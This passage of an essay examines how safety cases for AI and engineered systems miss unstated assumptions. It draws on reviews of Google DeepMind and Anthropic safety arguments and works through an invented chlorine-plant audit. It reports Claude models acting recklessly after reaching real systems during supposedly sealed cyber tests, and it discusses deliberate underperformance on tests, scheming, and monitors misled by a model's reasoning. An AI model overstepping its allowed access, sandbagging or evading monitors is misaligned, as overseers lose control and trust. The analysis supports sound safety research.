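Some of Google DeepMind's own ten defeaters are serious. For example, an AI might act too fast for people to oversee it, and a developer might weaken oversight to save money. Two of the ten describe the same possibility, that the tests underestimated the model, perhaps because it deliberately did badly. Google DeepMind stated these assumptions openly, but gave neither an estimate of the remaining risk nor a reason to accept it.

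Harshly criticizing developers for the doubts they disclose could discourage disclosure. Barrett and colleagues argue that a completed safety case should have no unresolved defeaters, so each of the ten doubts Google DeepMind disclosed counted against its safety case. The case would have looked stronger if Google DeepMind had kept them private. The reviewers recognize that public criticism may discourage developers from publishing, and they praise Google DeepMind for being unusually explicit about its argument's weaknesses.

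### How the reviewers found the gaps

The system diagram was particularly useful. The reviewers divided a realistic deployment into 11 components, including the model, the software that assembles its prompts, its memory, its access to tools, the monitors and the people who approve its work. They noted that Google DeepMind's tests covered only the model. Drawing all the components makes it easy to see which ones nobody has tested, so this technique depends less on inspiration than brainstorming does. However, people will still leave out any component they don't know about.

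Reading the cited sources also exposed a gap. To support its claim about situational awareness, Google DeepMind cited a paper that explains why awareness matters for deception. The same paper discusses failures that don't require awareness, such as a model learning to exploit flaws in how its developers score it, but Google DeepMind left these out. A reviewer who checked only whether the paper supported the sentence citing it would have missed the omission.

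The reviewers' historical counterexamples are less convincing. They challenge the claim that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm", which Google DeepMind used to argue that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, costing the firm more than $460 million.

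The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Both cases were also accidents, while Google DeepMind was writing about sabotage. The reviewers can fairly answer that oversight that lets an honest mistake through could also let through sabotage that looks like one. CrowdStrike is therefore a good counterexample to the claim Google DeepMind wrote, and some evidence against the claim it probably intended.

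The comparison with human employees also depends on three premises, and Barrett and colleagues think the safety case establishes none of them. The first is that ordinary oversight has been enough to prevent severe harm by insiders in the past. The second is that companies watch AI systems at least as closely as they watch employees. The third is that AI systems resemble people in the ways that affect oversight. The CrowdStrike case challenges the first premise, and Google DeepMind's own defeaters challenge the other two.

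The reviewers, one of whom (Robin Bloomfield) helped develop Assurance 2.0, credit their structured method with helping them find important problems. But by their own account, many of their later findings were already present when they combined the doubts each member had written after reading the safety case individually. Members with more experience of AI and safety work spotted more problems at that stage. Choosing experienced reviewers and having them write separately may therefore have mattered more than the framework.

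The team even lost some findings during the structured work. At the end of the project, it returned to its initial doubts and found several significant ones that nobody had developed. One was that the safety case treated scheming as an ability that a model either has or lacks, when a model might have it partially. Another was that a model would not need stealth if the monitoring didn't work. The team recovered them only because it had kept its original notes and compared them with its results.

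A large number of tests can also make a safety case's coverage look better than it is. Google DeepMind used 11 tests of situational awareness, but the reviewers counted about three distinct ones, because nine of the 11 tested whether a model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task.

### What older safety engineering would expect

Feakins and colleagues compare AI safety cases with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They mainly criticize AI safety cases for concentrating on whether a finished model is safe to deploy. In older industries, engineers begin the safety case during development and maintain it until they retire the system. This lets them cite their design choices, as well as tests that found no problems, as evidence that the design is safe.

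Starting earlier could help with unstated assumptions, because people make many of the relevant choices during development. An engineer who filters dangerous material out of the training data knows at the time what the filter is likely to miss. If nobody records those likely gaps, a reviewer who sees only the finished model may have no way to discover the assumption that the filter worked.

Feakins and colleagues also want developers to identify hazards systematically, record them in a hazard log, reduce the risks and document who has accepted whatever risk remains. They acknowledge that it is still unclear which hazards a developer of frontier AI should include. Their example argument covers two hazards, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction, and has a separate box for confidence that the list of hazardous behaviors is complete. The separate box is useful because reviewers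 can then ask what supports the claim that the list is complete.

One published template has been criticized for attaching evidence directly to the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel cyberattack", with no argument in between. Suppose a developer's evidence is that testers saw no novel attacks. The claim follows only if the testers would have seen such an attack had the system been capable of one. That premise is much harder to overlook if the developer has to write out the argument between the evidence and the claim.

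However, the older methods do not guarantee a complete list. The British military contractors' hazard logs and the hospital teams' lists were both incomplete. Feakins and colleagues make a good case that AI developers should use these methods, but they do not measure how much the methods would find.

Safety engineers also disagree about adversarial arguments. Barrett and colleagues recommend counter-cases, while Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal that reviewers assess a "risk case", which argues that a system is dangerous, alongside each safety case. They point out that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases. But they add that engineers originally designed them to replace safety cases, so the rejection may be only weak evidence against using the two together. The Google DeepMind review is modest evidence for writing counter-cases, since the reviewers found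 them useful for connecting separate doubts into an argument.

AI also breaks some assumptions that were safe to make in older safety cases. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that engineers traditionally specify a system in advance, analyze its hazards and then change it only through a controlled process. Developers of large AI models discover many of a model's abilities after training it, and a company that builds a product on somebody else's model may not know when the supplier changes it. An AI developer therefore needs to write down and check the assumption that the model in use is the one that was tested, which would have been trivial for a mechanical valve.

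### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The AI company Anthropic publishes risk reports, which are similar to safety cases. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems.

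The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

This verdict changes which assumption matters most. If the conclusion depends mainly on the model's limited ability, it could fail with the next model even if the safeguards don't change. A reader who saw only that Anthropic and METR both considered the risk low would miss this. The American agencies' agreement about Iraq's nuclear program hid a similar difference.

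Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes an explicit claim about completeness, "Claim 7: Threat modeling is sufficient", which means roughly that Anthropic has considered the routes to catastrophe that matter. Stating this explicitly is useful because reviewers can then challenge it. But the claim gets only about two of the more than 60 pages that the report spends on misalignment. It is also close to a catch-all, since almost any harm that Anthropic failed to consider would make it false.

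Reviewers' access to information limits what they can find. METR's October review relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and METR describes the review as relatively lightweight. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider could not have learned this from the public report, however carefully they read it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though METR reports that Anthropic made no redactions and that the review kept all of METR's conclusions.

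METR has criticized Anthropic's reasoning on other risks as well. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think the February 2026 report adequately supported its conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research. METR had much more access to private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report. METR agreed that the risk was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

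An early-warning threshold is a signpost in RAND's sense, and it is useful only if it is clear when a model has crossed it. If a developer and a well-informed reviewer disagree about this, the developer may not act in time.

These reviews show that experts can find serious weaknesses in a safety argument even when they accept its conclusion, but the reviews do not measure what share of the weaknesses the experts found.

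### A test that was not isolated

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that several of its Claude models had gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests built by a partner. The models were supposed to be working in sealed simulations, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident to the original three.

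The false assumption was that the tests had no internet connection. It was written down in all four sets of instructions, which told the model it had no internet access. But Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that neither the company nor its partner knew about the misconfiguration, which resulted from a misunderstanding between them.

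A key assumptions check that only confirmed the premise was written down would have missed the problem. Somebody also had to test the premise, which would have been fairly easy. Anthropic writes that checking every path to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The premise was in the instructions to the model, as something for it to believe. It would have been more useful in a list of assumptions for a person to check.

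One false assumption can hide the need for several precautions, and other decisions here also depended on the premise that the network was sealed. Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards it puts on its public products, because it wanted to measure what the underlying models could do. It acknowledges that this is safe only if the test is properly contained. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to target. Someone who believed the network was sealed would have had little reason to specify them, because they would have thought the model couldn't reach anything else.

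Barrett and colleagues described a failure of this kind in April 2026, three months before Anthropic discovered its own. One of their hypothetical routes to severe harm at Google DeepMind starts with a researcher testing an AI agent in an environment with unrestricted internet access. They judged this moderately plausible and noted that the agent would not need stealth or situational awareness. At least one of Anthropic's incidents had happened that January, but nobody had noticed it yet.

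This is some of the best available evidence that imagining failures can reveal an important assumption in AI safety. The evidence is limited because the reviewers described many possible failures, misconfigured networks are a familiar problem in computing, and the reviewers were writing about a different company. Still, their scenario was specific enough that a developer who read it could have checked the network.

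Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents itself assumed that the models' written reasoning showed what they believed. In July, the company used that reasoning to conclude that the models had believed they were in a simulation, and it treated the incidents as mainly operational failures. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs on that basis. Its researchers had rerun parts of the tests with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity. They concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had acted recklessly.

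The July explanation therefore depended on a premise Anthropic had not stated: that a model's written reasoning reveals what it believes. Many AI safety arguments could depend on the same premise, because developers often monitor models by reading their reasoning.

### Can anyone list the assumptions about the world?

Researchers disagree about whether people can ever write a complete enough list of assumptions for the settings that matter most. Andrew Dickson, a critic of the 2024 paper that set out guaranteed safe AI, objects that nobody has an adequate model of the physical and social world to base safety proofs on, or an adequate list of the assumptions those proofs would need. Defenders of the paper reply that developers can limit what a guarantee covers and monitor its assumptions while the system runs.

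Dickson's objection is strongest for broad claims. To prove that an AI system will never cause severe harm, a developer would need to describe everything the system could affect, including how people would respond to it. The Google DeepMind reviewers found at least three unstated assumptions even in a narrower argument about one model inside one company. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to be difficult to use on general-purpose neural networks, given long-standing doubts about how practical these methods are for simpler software.

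The objection concerns the model of the world, so AI systems' growing ability to write proofs does not answer it.

Limiting the scope of a guarantee can greatly reduce the number of assumptions it needs. For example, "this controller never orders a speed above 10 meters per second" needs far fewer assumptions than "this car never injures anyone". Barrett and colleagues similarly suggested that Google DeepMind either narrow its main claim to scheming in a particular setting or add arguments about the other routes to harm.

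However, narrowing a claim does not remove the dangers it leaves out. If Google DeepMind had claimed only that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause harm by scheming, its argument would not have needed the assumption that oversight stops harm from all other causes. Someone deciding whether to deploy the model would still have needed to know whether that assumption was true. A complete list of the assumptions behind a narrow guarantee may therefore omit some that the deployment decision depends on.

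Monitoring can also deal with some assumptions that engineers can't prove. An automatic alarm could have warned Anthropic as soon as a test computer reached the internet. Anthropic had written down the assumption that this wouldn't happen, but nobody was monitoring it, so the defenders' reply works only if developers do the monitoring. If nobody has listed an assumption, a more general monitor may detect the problem too late, as it would with the toy car.

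The two sides are partly discussing different guarantees. The defenders are probably right about narrow claims in well-understood settings where a failure would be visible and reversible. Dickson has the better argument about catastrophes involving many people and organizations, because no one has shown how to list the assumptions behind a guarantee against them.

### Language models as searchers

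Language models could make searches for assumptions much cheaper. A team can ask a model to examine every paragraph of a safety case, then repeat the search with different instructions, at a cost few human reviewers could match. So far, there is less evidence about the assumptions models miss than about the ones they produce. The 2025 trial of an automated key assumptions check produced about 30 assumptions of uneven quality, but gave no estimate of what share of the assumptions it had found.

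In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) used language models to estimate the probability that each basic claim in a safety case is true. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own, with language models in place of all the experts. Stephen Barrett, who led this work, also led the later review of Google DeepMind's safety case.

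They present this as more reproducible than asking human experts and potentially more transparent. Reproducibility helps a regulator check a developer's figures. But models with similar training may make the same mistakes, as similar teams of people do, so agreement on a simulated panel is weaker evidence than agreement among people with different backgrounds.

The study also shows how hard it is to reach high confidence in a safety case. The researchers examined a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks that had only seven components. If all seven must hold and they are independent, 95 percent confidence in the result requires about 99.3 percent confidence in each one, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. The researchers doubt that anyone could be that confident about components that concern uncertain future events, and a full safety case would be even harder.

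Even this calculation covers only the components on the list. Suppose a panel is correctly 95 percent confident that all seven hold, but there is also a 20 percent chance that an assumption missing from the list is false and would break the argument. If these are independent, the chance that the argument holds is 0.95 × 0.8, or 76 percent. Debating the seven components more carefully can improve the panel's 95 percent figure, but it doesn't reduce the 20 percent risk from missing assumptions.

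Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend finding defeaters by using critics from outside the developer, with the explicit goal of finding flaws. They suggest prioritising the defeaters by how much each one could reduce confidence in the main claim, whether it threatens the argument's logic, how likely it is to be right and how much work it would take to resolve. These criteria would also help a team sort a long list generated by a language model.

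A fair test of automatic defeater generation would withhold the defeaters that human reviewers found and count how many of them a model also finds. The Google DeepMind review provides 20 defeaters for such a test. However, a model trained after April 2026 may have these defeaters in its training data, so an unpublished safety case and review would give more trustworthy results.

Anthropic's investigation of its cybersecurity tests gives a rough idea of how an AI search can fail. Anthropic first used AI agents to help find tests in which a model might have reached the internet, and it reported three incidents after examining about 141,000 transcripts. It later discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, including one that contained a fourth incident. The first search therefore found three of the four incidents now known, and it missed the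 fourth at least partly because that transcript was not in the set examined.

The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is encouraging, but four incidents are a small test. A search with a 75 percent chance of finding any given incident would still find all four about 32 percent of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). Anthropic's staff also knew about the four incidents when they designed the search.

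A more worrying result is that a model checking another model can adopt the false assumption it needs to question. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning and look for sabotage or reckless behavior. They would have missed the most serious of the incidents because the model's reasoning led them to accept that everything was happening in a simulation. Something similar could happen if a developer gave a language model a persuasive safety case and asked it what was missing.

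Withholding the original reasoning from reviewers may help them find unstated assumptions. Anthropic's researchers took outputs that the model had seen during the incident and showed them to fresh copies of it, one at a time and without the earlier context. The fresh copies were much more likely to recognize signs of a real system. Since they had the same training as the original, the difference must have come largely from the earlier context. A team using language models to search for assumptions could therefore first give some copies only a description of the system and ask what must be true for it to be safe, then show other copies the developer's argument.

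This would not help with assumptions that training leads every copy of the model to overlook. In Anthropic's August risk report, Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risks Claude itself poses. Such a review may catch errors with little effort, but it shares any blind spots Claude has. If the models were misaligned in a way Anthropic had not detected, the reviewer might also have a reason to leave something out. In RAND's terms, it could then suppress an assumption as well as fail to recognize one.

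## How an audit of one assumption list would run

In this invented example, an AI system controls how much chlorine a water treatment plant adds to drinking water. Its developer has proved that the chlorine concentration at the plant's outlet always stays between 0.2 and 4.0 milligrams per liter (mg/L).

The limits are realistic. US federal regulations (eCFR) don't allow the disinfectant in water entering a distribution system to stay below 0.2 mg/L for more than four hours. *Disinfectant Control in Drinking Water Networks* (Elsherif, Taha and Abokifa, 2024) presents a controller designed for the same range of 0.2 to 4 mg/L. According to the paper, too little chlorine lets disease spread, but chlorine also reacts with other substances to form byproducts that may increase the risk of cancer.

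Two pipes with equal flows bring filtered water to the outlet, and a pump adds chlorine solution to one of them. The pipes meet at a cross-shaped junction, and an east main and a west main carry the water from there to the town. A sensor in the east main measures the chlorine concentration, and the controller adjusts the pump to keep the reading near 1.5 mg/L. The guarantee covers the water in both mains.

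The developer lists six assumptions:

1. The sensor's reading is within 0.10 mg/L or 15 percent, whichever is larger, of the concentration in the water it samples.
2. The total inflow stays between 8,000 and 12,000 liters per minute.
3. The pump reaches any rate the controller orders within ten seconds.
4. Chlorine decays at a rate between 0.1 and 1.0 per day.
5. Each liter of the stock solution contains 95 to 105 grams of chlorine.
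6. The controller reads the sensor and updates its order every minute.

The sensor bound matches the weekly accuracy check in EPA's *Drinking Water Instrumentation Data Integrity Checklists* (2022). A proof checker has confirmed that, in the developer's model, the concentration stays in range while all six assumptions are true. The checker would have rejected a proof that assumed only a maximum inflow, because the same dose makes a stronger mixture when less water flows.

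### Which technique to use first

The premortem should come first, before its participants have read the list. People who see the six items will probably think about sensors, pumps and solution strength, and may forget everything else. A second group can read the plant's documents as RAND does at the same time. If the groups work separately, the overlap between the assumptions they find gives a rough estimate of how many both have missed. The key assumptions check should come last, so the team can apply it to everything both groups have found.

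The document group should include plant staff, and the premortem should include several people who have never worked at the plant. Dewar and colleagues write that knowledge of the organization is crucial for identifying its assumptions, but that outsiders may be better at imagining changes that would break them. They also recommend using possible causes of failure to find more assumptions, especially implicit ones.

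No experiment described so far has compared different orders, so this order is a judgment call. It also differs from the usual advice to intelligence analysts, which is to do the check at both the start and the end of a project. A developer could follow that advice by doing a check before starting the proof. For an outside audit of a finished proof, the check at the end matters more.

### What each technique finds

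In the premortem, the leader announces that the controller has been running for a year and that the chlorine has gone badly out of range. A maintenance technician writes that somebody moved the sensor upstream of the dosing point while repairing a pipe. Others write that the solution tank ran dry, that something in the river used up the chlorine, and that the sensor read zero because there was too *much* chlorine.

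The moved sensor is a realistic worry. EPA tells plants to check that the sampling point is far enough downstream of the dosing point for the chlorine to mix and react. It suggests ten pipe diameters for turbulent flow and more than 100 for smooth flow.

The document group finds the sentence "The controller will set the pump rate every minute". It asks what must be true for the developer to rely on this, and answers that nobody else will set the rate. But the plant's operating procedures let the shift supervisor take over at any time. The group therefore proposes the assumption "operators will not switch to manual control".

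Operators may have good reasons to take over. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* describes a real product that adjusts chemical doses and lets operators take manual control at any time. The company's chief executive gives the example of an operator who knows that a football game will increase the load on the system, which is information the software lacks. A federal rule reprinted by CustomsMobile lets utilities exceed the normal chlorine limit for as long as necessary to protect public health. An operator responding to contamination could therefore break the guarantee deliberately and legally.

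For the key assumptions check, the team writes down the conclusion "The chlorine at this plant will stay in range" and asks whether it follows from the listed premises. It doesn't, because the proof is about a particular program, and the list is missing the assumption that "the deployed software is the verified software".

That assumption would be false for a product that keeps learning. The software WaterWorld describes starts with a year or two of the plant's historical data, then continuously adapts as new data arrive. A proof about the program as installed might not apply a week later.

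### Testing the candidates

A candidate assumption belongs on the list if the concentration can leave the range when that assumption is false and every listed assumption is true. The team tests the moved sensor by supposing that it now samples water that has not yet received chlorine.

All six listed assumptions can still be true. The sensor correctly detects no chlorine in the water passing it, so the controller keeps increasing the dose. At full speed, the pump adds one liter of solution per minute, which contains about 100,000 milligrams of chlorine. With an inflow of 10,000 liters per minute, this brings the concentration to about 10 mg/L, well above the limit of 4.0 mg/L. "The sensor is downstream of the dosing point" is therefore a new assumption.

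This result depends on the wording of the first item. If the developer had written that the reading is close to the concentration *at the outlet*, moving the sensor would have made that item false, and the list would already have covered the problem. The developer's narrower wording is easier to check, because a technician can test the sensor against a sample from the same tap, but the list then needs a second item about where the tap is.

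The assumptions about manual control and the deployed software also pass. An operator or a faulty update can set a dose of 5 mg/L without affecting any of the six listed items. "The solution tank never runs empty" passes too, because an empty tank leaves the pump with nothing to add until the next delivery but doesn't change the strength of the solution delivered.

The candidate "very high chlorine will not make the sensor read zero" fails the test. The problem it concerns is real. Albany County, New York, warns pool operators that a common color test for chlorine works only up to about 10 parts per million (about 10 mg/L). Above that, chlorine can bleach the dye and produce a low or zero reading. Inspectors there measured more than 50 parts per million in some pools whose operators had gotten satisfactory readings.

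But if the plant's sensor reads zero when the true concentration is 50 mg/L, the listed bound on sensor error is false, so this case doesn't show that the list is incomplete. Bleaching also couldn't start the problem, because it happens only when the concentration is already far above 4.0 mg/L. The team rejects the candidate but records it beside the first item as a way that item could fail. Somebody should still check what the sensor does at high concentrations, because a false zero would lead the controller to add even more chlorine.

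The chemical in the river is harder to classify because the fourth item is ambiguous. Developers of chlorine controllers most often use a model in which the concentration c falls at a rate proportional to itself:

dc/dt = −kc,

where k is the decay rate. Elsherif and colleagues point out that this model doesn't account for chlorine reacting with other substances, such as contaminants that enter the pipes. They add a second substance to the model to represent these reactions.

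Suppose k is 0.5 per day in the plant's normal water, but a spill upstream brings in a chemical that consumes chlorine faster than the pump can replace it. If the fourth item covers only normal decay, it is still true, and the list needs another assumption about contaminants. If it covers every loss of chlorine, the spill makes it false, and the list isn't missing an assumption. The team can't finish the test until the developer chooses a meaning for the item. A careless team might skip the test because "decay rate" is already on the list and seems to cover the subject.

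### What to do with each new assumption

The team has four possible responses to each new assumption, and may need more than one.

| New assumption | Add to the formal model | Monitor with a signpost | Act to keep it true | Prepare for its failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor is downstream of the dosing point | Give the sensor a position | The reading doesn't rise after the dose does | Lock the sampling tap in place | Limit the pump's speed independently of the controller |
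| The tank never runs empty | Include the tank's level and refills | The level falls below two days' supply | Schedule deliveries | Keep a spare tank |
| The deployed software is the verified software | Prove limits on a small, fixed program that can overrule the AI | The installed file differs from the verified one | Block updates until somebody has repeated the proof | Keep the last verified version ready |
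| Operators do not use manual control | Limit the guarantee to automatic operation | Somebody switches to manual | Usually undesirable | Train operators and sound an alarm near either limit |

The second response to the software problem would not suit a system that keeps learning, because the installed file would soon differ from the verified one. The developer could instead put a small, unchanging program between the AI and the pump. If the developer proves that this program blocks every dangerous order, the AI can keep learning without invalidating the proof.

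The plant should probably allow operators to take manual control, even though this breaks one of the guarantee's assumptions. Forbidding manual control would preserve the guarantee but prevent operators from responding to an emergency. Limiting the guarantee to automatic operation is more honest, although the town then needs another protection while an operator is in control.

The team can use a rule from Dewar and colleagues to decide which actions it must take immediately. Planners ask whether they will have warning that an assumption is failing early enough to act. If no warning is likely, they ask whether they could act quickly enough after the failure. They can safely wait if either answer is yes, and should otherwise consider acting now.

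At the usual rate of 0.15 liters per minute, the pump uses 216 liters a day, so a 1,500-liter tank lasts about a week. Staff who watch the level therefore have plenty of time to order more when it gets low.

The moved sensor leaves very little time to respond. Suppose the controller can raise the pump rate by 0.05 liters per minute at each one-minute update. It can then go from 0.15 to 0.40 liters per minute in five minutes, which brings the concentration to 4.0 mg/L at an inflow of 10,000 liters per minute. If an operator takes 20 minutes to respond to an alarm, the alarm alone is not enough, and the plant should limit the pump rate before switching the controller on.

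Dewar and colleagues also warn that preparing for a failure can make it more likely. Their example is a person who tries to look fierce to a wild animal while backing away, which may invite an attack. At the plant, technicians who know there is a backup sensor may be less careful about moving the main one, and if the same crew maintains both sensors, it may move both.

The developer then has to repeat the proof with the revised model, and may discover new premises. For example, a model that includes the tank's level also needs an assumption about how quickly deliveries arrive. The team should test the longer list again and show it to someone who took no part in the audit.

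### An assumption all three techniques would probably miss

The proof uses a single number for the chlorine concentration in both mains. This assumes that water from the two pipes mixes completely at the junction, so that a sensor in the east main also measures the concentration in the west main.

That is a common way to model a junction. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Solute Transport and Mixing*, EPANET, the industry-standard software for modeling water networks, assumes that water mixes instantly and completely where pipes meet. *Quality-Aware Hydraulic Control in Drinking Water Networks via Controllability Proxies* (2024) makes the same assumption and states it in an appendix. But Sandia's experiments and computer simulations showed that mixing is incomplete, especially in cross-shaped junctions. The two streams tend to turn away from each other, and how much they mix depends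 partly on their relative momentum.

Suppose 90 percent of the water in the east main comes from the dosed pipe and 10 percent from the undosed one. Because the flows are equal, the west main gets only 10 percent of its water from the dosed pipe. To make the sensor read 1.5 mg/L, the controller brings the dosed pipe to 1.5 / 0.9, or about 1.67 mg/L. The west main then carries 0.1 × 1.67, or about 0.17 mg/L, which is below the lower limit, even though all six listed assumptions and the four that the audit added are true.

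The document group would probably miss the assumption of complete mixing because it came with the developer's modeling software. Nobody at the plant decided to make it, so the plant's documents contain no choice for the group to question. In the key assumptions check, people ask what must be true for "the concentration" to stay in range, so they are already treating the two mains as one. In the premortem, people look for something that went wrong, but mixing has been incomplete since the plant opened, so there is no event for them to find.

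The toy car's missing premise was easier to find because most adults know that cars take time to stop, while few have any experience of chlorine passing through a junction. A specialist in water-quality modeling might spot the problem at once, as might a team that asked which processes are instantaneous in the model. But a team of software verifiers and plant operators could follow all three procedures carefully and still have no reason to mention the problem.

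Plant staff could discover the problem without thinking of mixing. A technician could take a sample from the west main, which would test the guaranteed property directly. An engineer could also compare the amount of solution the pump uses with the model's prediction. With complete mixing, the pump would need 0.15 liters per minute at an inflow of 10,000, but here it uses only about 0.083, which is 44 percent less. Assumptions about decay and solution strength can't explain such a large difference, so the engineer would know something was wrong with the model.

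Once the developer knows about the problem, they could try to prove that both mains stay in range for every amount of mixing between two limits. Sandia's researchers developed a model that gives a lower limit, and complete mixing is the upper limit. At this plant the proof would fail, which would show that the plant should add chlorine to both pipes or add it after they meet.

### Testing recall by deleting assumptions

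An invented audit can only illustrate the techniques, because its author chose what they would find. Researchers could test the techniques by deleting known assumptions from finished lists and measuring what share of them teams recover.

The researchers would have to choose the deletions carefully. If they removed the pump's response time from the chlorine proof, a proof checker would detect the gap without human help. They should instead delete assumptions that connect the model to the world, such as the sensor's position. They should also remove other references to the deleted items from the documents, because a maintenance manual with a chapter called "Keeping the sensor downstream" would reveal the missing assumption.

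Suppose the researchers delete six assumptions from each list. They randomly assign each team of four people to read documents as RAND does, run a key assumptions check, run a premortem, or serve as a control group with no training in any technique. They give every team the same documents and the same amount of time, and tell every team that the list may be incomplete. The control group needs this hint too, because the hint alone may help people find more assumptions. The researchers should also include some lists with no deletions, so that teams can't assume there is always something to find.

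Judges who don't know which technique a team used would count how many of the six the team recovered. They would need to decide in advance whether an answer like "the sensor could be faulty" counts as finding "the sensor is downstream of the dosing point". It probably shouldn't, since replacing the sensor wouldn't fix the problem.

Teams will also suggest assumptions that the researchers didn't delete. The judges can apply the same completeness test to these as to the candidates at the chlorine plant. Suggestions that fail lower a team's precision, but any that pass are real gaps in a list that somebody considered finished, and the list's owner should hear about them.

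The trial would have to be much larger than the torpedo experiment, which had about 20 teams. Suppose control teams recover two of the six assumptions on average, teams using a technique recover three, and results within each group have a standard deviation of 1.2. The researchers would need about 23 teams per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Four groups would require 92 teams, or 368 people. Giving each team several lists would reduce the number of teams needed, because one lucky guess would matter less. A fifth group could use all three techniques in the order suggested here, with the same total time, to test whether combining them works better than spending all the time on one.

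Deleted items may be easier to find than assumptions nobody has thought of, because someone has already noticed each of them, often someone with the same training as the participants. The remaining items may also hint at what is missing. If a list covers the pump, the solution and the controller, the sensor is obviously missing, but nothing on the chlorine plant's list suggests the junction.

A harder version would use lists that their owners had corrected after an accident, an experiment or years of use. The researchers would give participants the original versions and check whether they found the assumptions that were added later. The experts who wrote the lists had missed these assumptions, so finding them would be better evidence that a technique can find what experts overlook. Complete mixing would be a good item for participants who didn't already know about the experiments that disproved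 it.

Researchers could then compare recall on the two kinds of item. If teams recovered 60 percent of the ordinary deletions but only 20 percent of the late additions, a developer should not use the 60 percent figure to estimate what share of unknown assumptions an audit will find. Even 20 percent could be too high, because somebody did eventually discover the late additions.
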